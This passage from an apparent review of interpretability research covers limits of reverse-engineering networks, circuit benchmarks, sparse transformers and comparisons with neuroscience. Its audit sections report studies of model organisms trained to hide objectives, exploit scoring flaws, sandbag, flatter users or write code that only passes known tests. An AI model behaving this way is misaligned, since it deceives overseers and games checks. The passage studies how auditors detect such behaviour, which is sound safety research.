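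Access alone therefore doesn't make the search feasible. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), by the same three researchers, describes the contrary belief as "folklore" in the cognitive sciences. The results don't favour neuroscience either. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already proved that people who try to explain cognition through its circuits would face a similar difficulty, even with many other obstacles gone.

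### Whether a short explanation exists

A researcher could have unlimited computing time and still find no explanation short enough to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, take this possibility seriously. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines, which specify the network's architecture and how it learns, but our understanding of the trained network is far shallower. They suspect that brains are similar, with rules for development and learning that are much simpler than the brains they produce.

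In one sense, the code, the training data and the random starting values completely describe the trained network, because running the code again would reproduce its weights. But this description is long. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an explanation of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. The description also leaves most questions about the network unanswered. For example, someone would still have to train the network and examine it to learn what a curve detector does.

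Lillicrap and Kording say that a better explanation, in the right intermediate language, would let people write a powerful image-recognition or Go-playing network directly, without training it. Cammarata and colleagues did this for one part of InceptionV1 by making curve detectors by hand. The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition are also far shorter than the lists of weights that implement them. Some trained networks, and some parts of larger ones, clearly have compact descriptions.

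Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect short explanations for more of a network's behaviour. A network that handles new data well must have learned regularities in its training data, and a regularity allows a shorter description. A network that had only memorised its examples would have no basis for handling a new one.

A useful network is therefore unlikely to be completely incompressible, but we still don't know how short its description can be. Suppose a model stores which of ten sports each of a million athletes plays, with no pattern in the answers. Any complete description of the model must contain about 3.3 million bits for those facts alone. The lookup mechanism might still fit on a page, so researchers could understand how the model retrieves facts without having a short account of everything it stores.

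A model can use a complicated mechanism even for a task with a simple rule. Schoolchildren learn a short procedure for addition, but Claude 3.5 Haiku combines many rough estimates and small lookup tables, and almost none of its features represent the full answer until the last layers. Similarly, a short explanation of Turner and colleagues' tiny language model could describe the most important virtual weights but would leave out many small effects that together matter.

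In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that complexity is now a bigger obstacle than lack of access. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict overall properties of training and trained networks while deliberately leaving out some details, much as physicists can describe a gas without following each molecule. Such a theory might predict how well a larger model will perform, but an engineer who wants to know why a model refused a particular request would still need to look inside it.

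### Automatic labels

If people can't read millions of features, language models might do it for them. Developers already use language models to draft and score feature labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. When the researchers checked labels for addition features against every possible sum, they found numerous errors in those they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal.

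Small error rates matter because an explanation depends on many labels. Suppose an automatic labeller is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A dictionary of 30 million features would have about three million wrong labels, and a graph with 55 features would have about a 0.3% chance of being labelled entirely correctly. At 99% accuracy, that chance rises to 58%.

People could check a random sample of 1,000 labels and estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, but they wouldn't know which of the unchecked labels were wrong. They would also need a good test of whether a label is right. Predicting a feature's activity from its description is a weak test, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored almost as well on it as ordinary ones.

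Language models that read weights directly have made similar mistakes. Ahmed could tell that Claude had misnamed an image classifier's outputs because he had rearranged them himself, but nobody knows the right answer in advance for most features of a large model. Automation therefore moves much of the human work from reading to checking. This could still save a lot of time when a computer can test an explanation's predictions. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as its own research direction and propose guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

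### New models replace old ones

Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after Anthropic released the model in October 2024. By 2026, Gurnee and colleagues were studying Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Ahmed was using Claude Opus 5.5. A transcoder learns to imitate one particular model, so researchers normally have to train another transcoder and label its features to trace a new model. Ameisen and colleagues say that this training can be expensive, but that researchers can then use the transcoder for many prompts.

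Interpretability researchers can keep a model unchanged forever, but by the time they can fully explain it, everyone might have moved on to models with different architectures. Neuroscientists have this problem to a lesser degree. No two mice have the same brain, but the basic structure of the mouse visual cortex won't change from one year to the next.

How much this matters depends on which findings carry over to other models. Curve detectors recur across vision models, but many dictionary entries don't reappear even in a second dictionary for the same model. Studying broad mechanisms and developing good methods are therefore more likely to be worth the effort than cataloguing one model's features.

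### Useful tasks or complete understanding

Researchers have responded to these limits in two ways, which Barez and colleagues call pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Pragmatic researchers choose a task, such as detecting harmful requests, and use whatever they can learn about the model's internals to do it better. Ambitious researchers still aim for a complete account of the mechanisms.

The pragmatic approach avoids several of the problems above. A monitor for harmful requests doesn't need the smallest possible circuit or a label for every feature, and its developers can measure how often it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* allows for this approach by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

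But the same review defends reverse-engineering on the grounds that networks may use concepts people wouldn't think to look for. Some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who searched only for fins and scales would have missed this. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar argument for starting with a model's features instead of a list of hypotheses. They studied a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. To their surprise, features representing those flaws were active in every conversation with the model's assistant character, even when the flaws were irrelevant.

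Lindsey and colleagues also say that simpler methods will remain useful, especially for testing a hypothesis once someone has thought of it. The two approaches differ most when a developer wants assurance that a model has no dangerous mechanism. One clear example can prove that such a mechanism exists, but a search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it covers the model's mechanisms. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden problem, and a method detects a quarter of such problems with no false alarms. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 16%. Finding nothing with a method that detects 95% of such problems would lower it to about 1%.

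A pragmatic researcher could fairly reply that a detector with a 95% success rate would be just as reassuring whether or not anyone understood the rest of the model. But it is hard to establish that rate for problems nobody has seen before. Lindsey and colleagues don't claim to have done so, and say their current methods would very likely miss important mechanisms.

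## Checking an explanation when the right answer is unknown

Researchers can calculate how often a method is right only when they test it on networks they already understand. Jonas and Kording could compare their results with a textbook description of the microprocessor they studied, but no such description exists for an ordinary trained network.

Full access to a network doesn't provide the right explanation of it. The file for the small network in the first section holds four numbers, and nothing in it shows that "report whether both inputs are on" describes them better than other words would. A researcher can reject a description that makes a wrong prediction, but a description may have passed every test so far only because nobody has thought of one it would fail.

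Researchers have therefore made networks for which they do know the answer, and they score their methods on those.

### Networks with a known circuit

One way to make a network whose workings are known is to start with a program. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know which part performs each step. But because these weights aren't trained, they may lack the overlapping features and backup parts that make trained networks hard to read. InterpBench instead uses networks trained to follow circuits chosen in advance.

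For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) followed InterpBench's example and trained a network to complete sentences about Mary and John, the name-completion task from the section on interventions, through a circuit they had specified. They then ran methods that rate how important each connection is. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so a perfect method gets 1 and guessing should get about 0.5.

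The benchmark also covers ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit. There, Mueller and colleagues measured how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (whole model − empty)

Faithfulness is calculated from the gap between two answers' logits. If the gap is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every part ablated and 4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. This was repeated for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The score is how far the results strayed from 1 overall, so 0 is best.

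Here are some of their results for the name-completion task:

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Training a mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than actually patching each one. Training a mask means learning which connections the network can lose without changing its answers.

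Patching, in the second row, measures exactly what each connection does by itself, and it gave the best circuits for GPT-2. Surprisingly, on the network with the known circuit, it usually ranked the true connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, and testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects. Whatever the reason, a method can find circuits that reproduce a model's answers very well and still be poor at identifying the right connections. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network shows how this can happen, because all 85 of its error-free circuits would get a perfect score for reproducing its answers.

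Attribution patching did well in all three columns, and that is a good reason to prefer it. But the 0.81 figure comes from a single network, whose circuit has a clear boundary because researchers defined one. In an ordinary model, thousands of small contributions may have no clear boundary between them, as in Turner and colleagues' tiny language model, so a method that is good at finding boundaries could produce one that doesn't exist.

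A second part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find the features that hold a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They swap those features between two questions and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. On easy science questions in Gemma-2 2B, swapping directions trained for this purpose gave the predicted answer 76% of the time, averaged over the layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 54% for selected SAE features. Across the whole benchmark, SAE features were no better than neurons.

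### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another team tries to find it. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.

In an influential 2025 audit, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Teams could inspect active SAE features, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was only one of several techniques in the audit. We therefore can't infer from the number of successful teams how much the features contributed.

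Audits can also fail when some of the models are harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game from the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors with access to internals correctly judged only one of five models, and two of five when they could also train the models.

Human auditors can't repeat a game after they learn the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. It investigated 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour had four models, which combined two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in each configuration it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted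 as a success if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write many different openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tool requires control over how text enters the audited model, but no access to the model's activations.

Tools that read or changed the activations helped much less, and only on some models. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. Five such tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with the tougher training against confession, the same tools lowered the success rate by an average of three to four percentage points.

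A success and a failure show why the average is so modest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. The auditor identified this in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that used no activations led to success in 15 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating.

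The auditor might therefore be at fault as well as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to make better use of the evidence. They also found that tools could distract an auditor from questions it would have asked without them. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

### When the model explains itself

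If a model will reveal its behaviour to anyone who asks the right question, comparisons like these can make a tool seem to uncover hidden information when it has only prompted a better question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed 720 small models to tell these two cases apart.

Each model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten pieces of information, using a rule that depends on one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether an AI system would violate a safety policy, and the rule might be that it would if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Some models learned to state their actual rule when asked. Others learned to give a confident but false reason, such as the user's trust score, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

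The auditor saw ten random cases with the model's decisions and then predicted its decisions on 90 more. When the model's explanations of its decisions were truthful, prompting it for them worked at least as well as any tool that used its internals. When the explanations were false or missing, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into likely next words, gave no reliable benefit.

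Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add for the best possible auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond what the earlier cases and the model's explanation already provide. If *I* is 0, the tool can't help. If *I* is 0.005 nats (the natural unit of information), the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. An evenly balanced yes-or-no decision contains 0.69 nats, so a gain of 5 points may require very little new information.

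The difference between gradients and the other tools comes down to what they measure. Suppose a model rates a car's power from 1 to 10 and computes its score for "buy" as

score = 2 × power − 10

The model's activations also represent the car's colour, because the description mentioned it. A tool that lists active features may therefore report both "powerful" and "red". The gradient measures how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. It is 2 for power and 0 for colour, so it identifies the input that matters. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts determined their models' decisions, while most other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the text.

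This is one of the clearer cases from 2026 in which examining a model's internals revealed something that a fixed set of its behaviour did not. But the auditor couldn't choose the cases. Someone free to question the model could change one fact at a time and see which changes altered the decision. Access to internals helps most when questions are expensive or when an auditor has only a record of past decisions.

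### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that no one had trained into the models. Their software searches a model's responses for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-27B predicted that a piece of code would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the software renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

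Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments on ordinary behaviour into questions with known answers, of the form "Would this edit change the behaviour?" The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if by 15 or less. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked it to predict the result. In some versions it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. One was an SAE, and the other two were language models trained to describe activations in words or answer questions about them.

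None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The result was similar when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and when another model adjusted each tool's prompts and settings overnight. A weak auditor is therefore a less likely explanation for the tools' failure to help here than in AuditBench.

The tools changed some of Opus's predictions, but they misled it about as much as they helped it. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, descriptions from one of the tools explicitly stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

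Such a tool might also be producing its answers from the words alone, without using the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this by giving the tool activations from identical words that followed different text, and checking whether the tool's answers differ as they should.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow tools that intervene on the model, since editing the prompt would have given Opus the answer and patching might have come close. Their result therefore applies only to reading activations. They also acknowledge that anyone who can run the model could answer these questions without a tool. The result matters more for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Researchers can't check a tool's answers to those questions, so they have less reason to trust one that didn't help on questions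 they could check.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has better access to its own workings than any outside tool does. They trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. The models improved with training, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after learning from the same data.

Supporters of these tools could reply that they are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had been used this way. In one, a model kept stating a wrong answer after reaching the right one in its reasoning, apparently because it had memorised a mislabelled problem. They report that Opus could have guessed the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour. This is a fair objection to the claim that only the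 tool could have suggested these causes, but a tool could still save time by narrowing down which plausible guesses to test first.

### Why planted behaviour can be easier to find

Activation-reading tools did better in some audits because planted behaviour can leave an obvious trace. For example, researchers have trained models to hint at a word while keeping it secret. An auditor can find the word by looking for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation. A similar search would not have exposed the cause of Gemma's mistake, because every possible cause, including "max" and "min", was in the prompt.

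Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the result of an audit depends on the way researchers plant the behaviour. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in discussions of military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, the habits were much easier to detect in some models than in others. They were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed examples of the habit into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards, and harder still in most models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers. SAEs gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

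This suggests that many audits make the task too easy. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that some may also make it too hard, because training a model to do one narrow thing can damage its other abilities, and a damaged model may be harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. They also re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, and the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

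The logit lens's poor result in *Pando* may partly reflect damage to the models. Damage can't fully explain it, because changes in general ability and naturalness accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. An audit is most informative when the model is otherwise normal and acquired the behaviour in a realistic way. Few of the models in these studies met both conditions.

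Together with the training effects, the 2026 results suggest that examining a model's internals is likely to help when the conversation lacks the crucial information and the tool can separate that information from everything else the model represents. It helped in such cases, as with a secret word or a falsely explained decision. It added little when the cause was in the prompt but it was hard to tell which part mattered. In AuditBench, it also added little when better questions could reveal the behaviour.

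### Testing a circuit for addition

Most explanations of a trained network can't be compared with a planted answer, but researchers can still set tests that these explanations could fail. The proposal that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, which is included in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, is a good candidate for such a test.

In this circuit, the model adds the last digits, and certain features at the position of the second number store whether there is a 1 to carry. Later parts of the circuit add the carry to the first digits. For 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.

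Researchers should write down the prediction before they run the model. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the proposed carry features are replaced with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the explanation is right, the model should then answer 32, the result of leaving out the carried one.

A rival explanation should predict a different result. The features might hold the total of the last digits, or the whole answer. They might also hold a rough estimate of the answer's size, which Claude 3.5 Haiku combines with the correct last digit. If so, the model should give a number near 77 that ends in 2. A second swap, from 18 + 36, is a useful control because that sum also has a carry of 1. If the features hold only the carry, the answer to 17 + 25 shouldn't change.

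| What the features hold | Answer after swap from 30 + 47 | Answer after swap from 18 + 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the carry | 32 | 42 |
| The total of the last digits | 37 | 44 |
| A rough size for the answer | 72 or 82 | 52 |
| The whole answer | 77 | 54 |
| Nothing the model uses | 42 | 42 |

A swap from 31 + 41 would be a poor test. The last digits add up to 2 with no carry, so both the carry explanation and the last-digits explanation would predict 32.

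The next step is to test the explanation on new sums, preferably with a new wording too. A computer usually finds the features by searching for the ones that best fit the explanation on a set of training sums, so a good fit on those sums is weak evidence for the explanation. The benchmark has six wordings for each sum, so a researcher could search with five and test with the sixth. If the prediction holds only for the familiar wordings, the features are tied to phrasing rather than to addition in general.

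Random baselines then show how much of the success to expect by chance. The last digits of two numbers have 100 possible combinations, and 45 of them produce a carry. Two random sums therefore have the same carry with probability

0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505

The explanation predicts no change for pairs whose carries match, so features that did nothing would agree with it about half the time. The researcher can avoid this by counting only pairs whose carries differ, and should also swap an equal number of randomly chosen directions in the same layer for comparison. The whole search can then be repeated on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps fitted an algorithm perfectly to such networks. If the addition search also succeeds on one, its success comes from the search rather than from anything the network learned.

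A researcher might therefore predict in advance that, on 200 new pairs with different carries, at least 180 answers will change by exactly ten in the predicted direction, and that no more than 10 will do so when random directions are used instead. These thresholds are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how much error is acceptable in the explanation. If only 120 answers change as predicted and the other 80 stay the same, the features might be one of two routes for the carry. The researcher could then look for a backup route by ablating these features and repeating the search.

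Mueller and colleagues' results give the carry explanation only limited support. At the best layer, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of swaps in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2 2B. The best figures for the position of the right answer in easy science questions were 84% and 88%. The methods may have missed the carry features, or these models may not add by carrying. To find out which, a researcher could sort the wrong answers by the rows of the table. Many answers like 72 and 82 would support the rough-size explanation, while scattered, unrelated numbers would suggest that the swap had disrupted the model.

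## Separating better access from an easier object of study

Whether interpretability is easier than neuroscience depends on the objects being studied as well as the tools for studying them. A network could be fully observable and still be harder than a brain to divide into parts that can be understood separately.

Two tiny networks show the difference. Both receive two numbers, *a* and *b*, and return them unchanged.

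Separate: h₁ = a, h₂ = b, y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂

Mixed: h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a − b, y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2, y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, both networks output 3 and 1. Setting h₁ to zero in the separate network removes the 3 and leaves the 1. In the mixed network, it changes both outputs, to 1 and −1. A researcher has perfect access to both networks, but only the separate one has a unit for each job. Choosing new units would undo the mixing here, but nobody knows how to do that reliably in a network with millions of units.

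### Regions, cell types and costly wiring

Brains have visible divisions, such as the substantia nigra, a midbrain structure that helps control movement. It sits in much the same place in every person, and other mammals have one too, so a map of one brain is a useful guide to another. But retraining a neural network from a different random start can put the same function in different units or spread it over several layers, and the original network's map may then be useless.

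Brain wiring is also sparse. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so most neurons connect to only a tiny fraction of the others. An adult neuron can't move the far end of a fibre to a different region. Whittington and Dorrell similarly argue that energy limits make single neurons easier to interpret.

Some early discoveries seem to support this view. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into certain parts of their own brains. They had located part of the brain's reward system without a connectome, but they hadn't learned how the tissue computes reward. Neuroscience has also had many more researchers over a much longer time, so its discoveries reflect that effort as well as the nature of the brain.

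Stable anatomy doesn't guarantee stable function, either, as the small networks with identical wiring and different jobs showed.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* gives a rough measure of how well anatomical divisions match functional ones. Its model of mouse vision summarises what each neuron responds to in 512 numbers. A simple classifier using only these numbers identified which of four neighbouring visual areas a neuron came from with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When sorting neurons into 11 cell types defined by shape, its accuracy was 32%, compared with 9% for guessing. Anatomy and function are related, but many neurons in one area respond much like neurons in another. A better model might separate the areas and cell types more cleanly, and telling visual cortex from motor cortex would surely be easier.

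Even a region with a well-established function may not be the only one that can perform it, since mice largely recovered while V1 was silenced. An atlas gives neuroscientists the advantage of knowing where to start looking, but its functional labels are approximate.

### Simple units and a known training history

Networks have some advantages as objects of study. A unit's arithmetic can be written on one line, whereas a biological neuron has branching inputs and complicated chemistry. Engineers also know how the layers fit together. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward units in ordinary language models provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, so individual units may be more useful for analysis than many researchers had assumed. But because the units are uniform, their form gives no clue to what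 each one does. Similarly, the 6502's organisation was not obvious even though the chip had only one type of transistor.

Developers also know what a network was trained to do, while neuroscientists have to guess what a brain region is for. Knowing the objective narrows the possible explanations less than one might expect. The clock and pizza networks were trained on the same sums with the same objective but learned different algorithms.

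The training data can help to explain where a behaviour came from. Among the methods that Barez and colleagues survey is TracIn, which uses checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. It estimates how much one training example helped with one test example by adding up, over the checkpoints,

influence = learning rate × (training gradient · test gradient)

A gradient shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of each training step. For example, a network with a single weight *w* might predict *wx*, with an error equal to half the squared difference from the right answer. At a checkpoint where *w* is 0, a training example with *x* = 1 and answer 2 has a gradient of −2, and a test example with *x* = 2 and answer 4 has a gradient of −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the influence is 0.1 × (−2) × (−8) = 1.6, which estimates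 how much the training step lowers the test error. Taking the step changes *w* to 0.2 and lowers the test error from 8 to 6.48, a drop of 1.52, which is close to the estimate.

This identifies the examples that pushed a network towards an answer, but not the procedure it learned from them. Checkpoints can help researchers identify the procedure, because a circuit that explains an ability should develop along with it. Similarly, the accuracy of Sutter and colleagues' linear map rose with Pythia's ability. Many things change at once during training, so matching timing doesn't prove that the circuit explains the ability. But researchers can resume training from a checkpoint with one thing changed. Neuroscientists can raise animals under controlled conditions, but they can't return an animal's brain to an earlier state.

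Most companies don't release the training data or checkpoints of their leading models, so outsiders usually have to study this history in smaller ones.

### Training a network to be easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the object of study and kept the access the same. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, and compared them with ordinary "dense" models. They could see and change everything in both kinds of model, so better access can't explain a difference between them.

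The two networks at the start of this section show why zero weights might help. The separate network needs four nonzero weights and the mixed one needs eight. With a limit of four nonzero weights, training could produce only the separate network, or a copy of it with units swapped or rescaled.

After each training update, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They usually reduced the number they kept gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

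The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used a search to freeze as many parts of the model as possible at their average activations while keeping the error at a set level, usually equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The circuits left unfrozen were roughly 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

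One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects an opening mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections, and its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model.

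Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation passed a demanding test by predicting a new failure, and the dense models' failure suggests that studying sparse models can teach us something about ordinary ones. This circuit was harder to isolate, though. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it without the task as a guide.

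Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Today's chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match leading ones, and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

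They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, by training "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on the only other task they report, and they call this work preliminary.

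### Whether the circuits are really simpler

A smaller circuit is an improvement only if the model uses it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. But the search also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around ten for choosing the right pronoun.

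In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first name. The search used only sentences that paired a male name with a female one. Matching the first name's gender works on these sentences, but so does choosing the opposite of the second name's. If the names are Leo and Samuel, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, but many of the circuits got almost none right. Drori concludes that the search is flawed, not necessarily the sparse training. He also replaced deleted parts with zeros, and suspects that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might give more faithful circuits.

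Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the circuit search by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters. The rule may cover at most half the text. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies, and separately only where it doesn't:

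score = the smaller of (recovery where the rule applies) and (1 − recovery elsewhere)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error from 2.00 to 2.10. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.02, a recovery of 80%. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.09, a recovery of 10%. The score is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.75.

On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable rule for when they matter. The fairest comparison is between two models with the same architecture that Drori trained on the same stories. In the sparse one, 9.6% of the nonzero weights had such a rule, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. Because about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, only about two of every 100 weights in it lack a reliable rule, compared with roughly 98 in the dense model. This supports the claim that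 sparse training produces a simpler object of study, though a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

### Limiting activity instead of connections

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit how many units can be active. Each feed-forward layer of their main model has 8,192 units, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal. Predictions of whether a unit would be active, based on descriptions written by a language model, were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The partly random dictionaries also scored well on this kind of test, but the difference between the sparse and dense models is harder to dismiss.

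They then trained dense layers to imitate the sparse ones. Each dense unit combined about 150 sparse units. Nearly the same calculation can therefore exist in a readable form and a tangled one, and full access to the tangled form doesn't reveal the readable one.

This kind of sparsity may also cost less. Across 35 models, the error in predicting text roughly followed

error = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

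where *M* is the relative width of the feed-forward layers and *K* is the number of units allowed to be active. To keep the error constant while reducing *K* from 64 to 8, *M* has to grow by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. The formula comes from five-layer models trained on simple children's stories, so it may not hold for large ones. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models with checkpoints from every tenth of training, which should let others study how readable units form.

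Limiting activity still allows each unit to connect to everything else. Gao's note *The Difference between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity* gives this as the reason to limit the weights, which directly removes interference weights. It also calls the expense of training weight-sparse models a "terrible cost".

### Digital twins of brain tissue

Neuroscientists who build digital twins get full access to a substitute for the brain, while the brain itself stays the same. The twin in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* has four parts. One uses eye position to work out what the mouse sees on the screen, and another tracks the mouse's running and pupil size. A large core turns the video into visual features. A readout predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at one place in the image.

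The researchers trained the shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the other parts to each new mouse. They scored predictions by dividing the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the highest correlation a perfect model could achieve, given the neurons' noise. With the shared core, the typical neuron in each new mouse passed a score of 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recording, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

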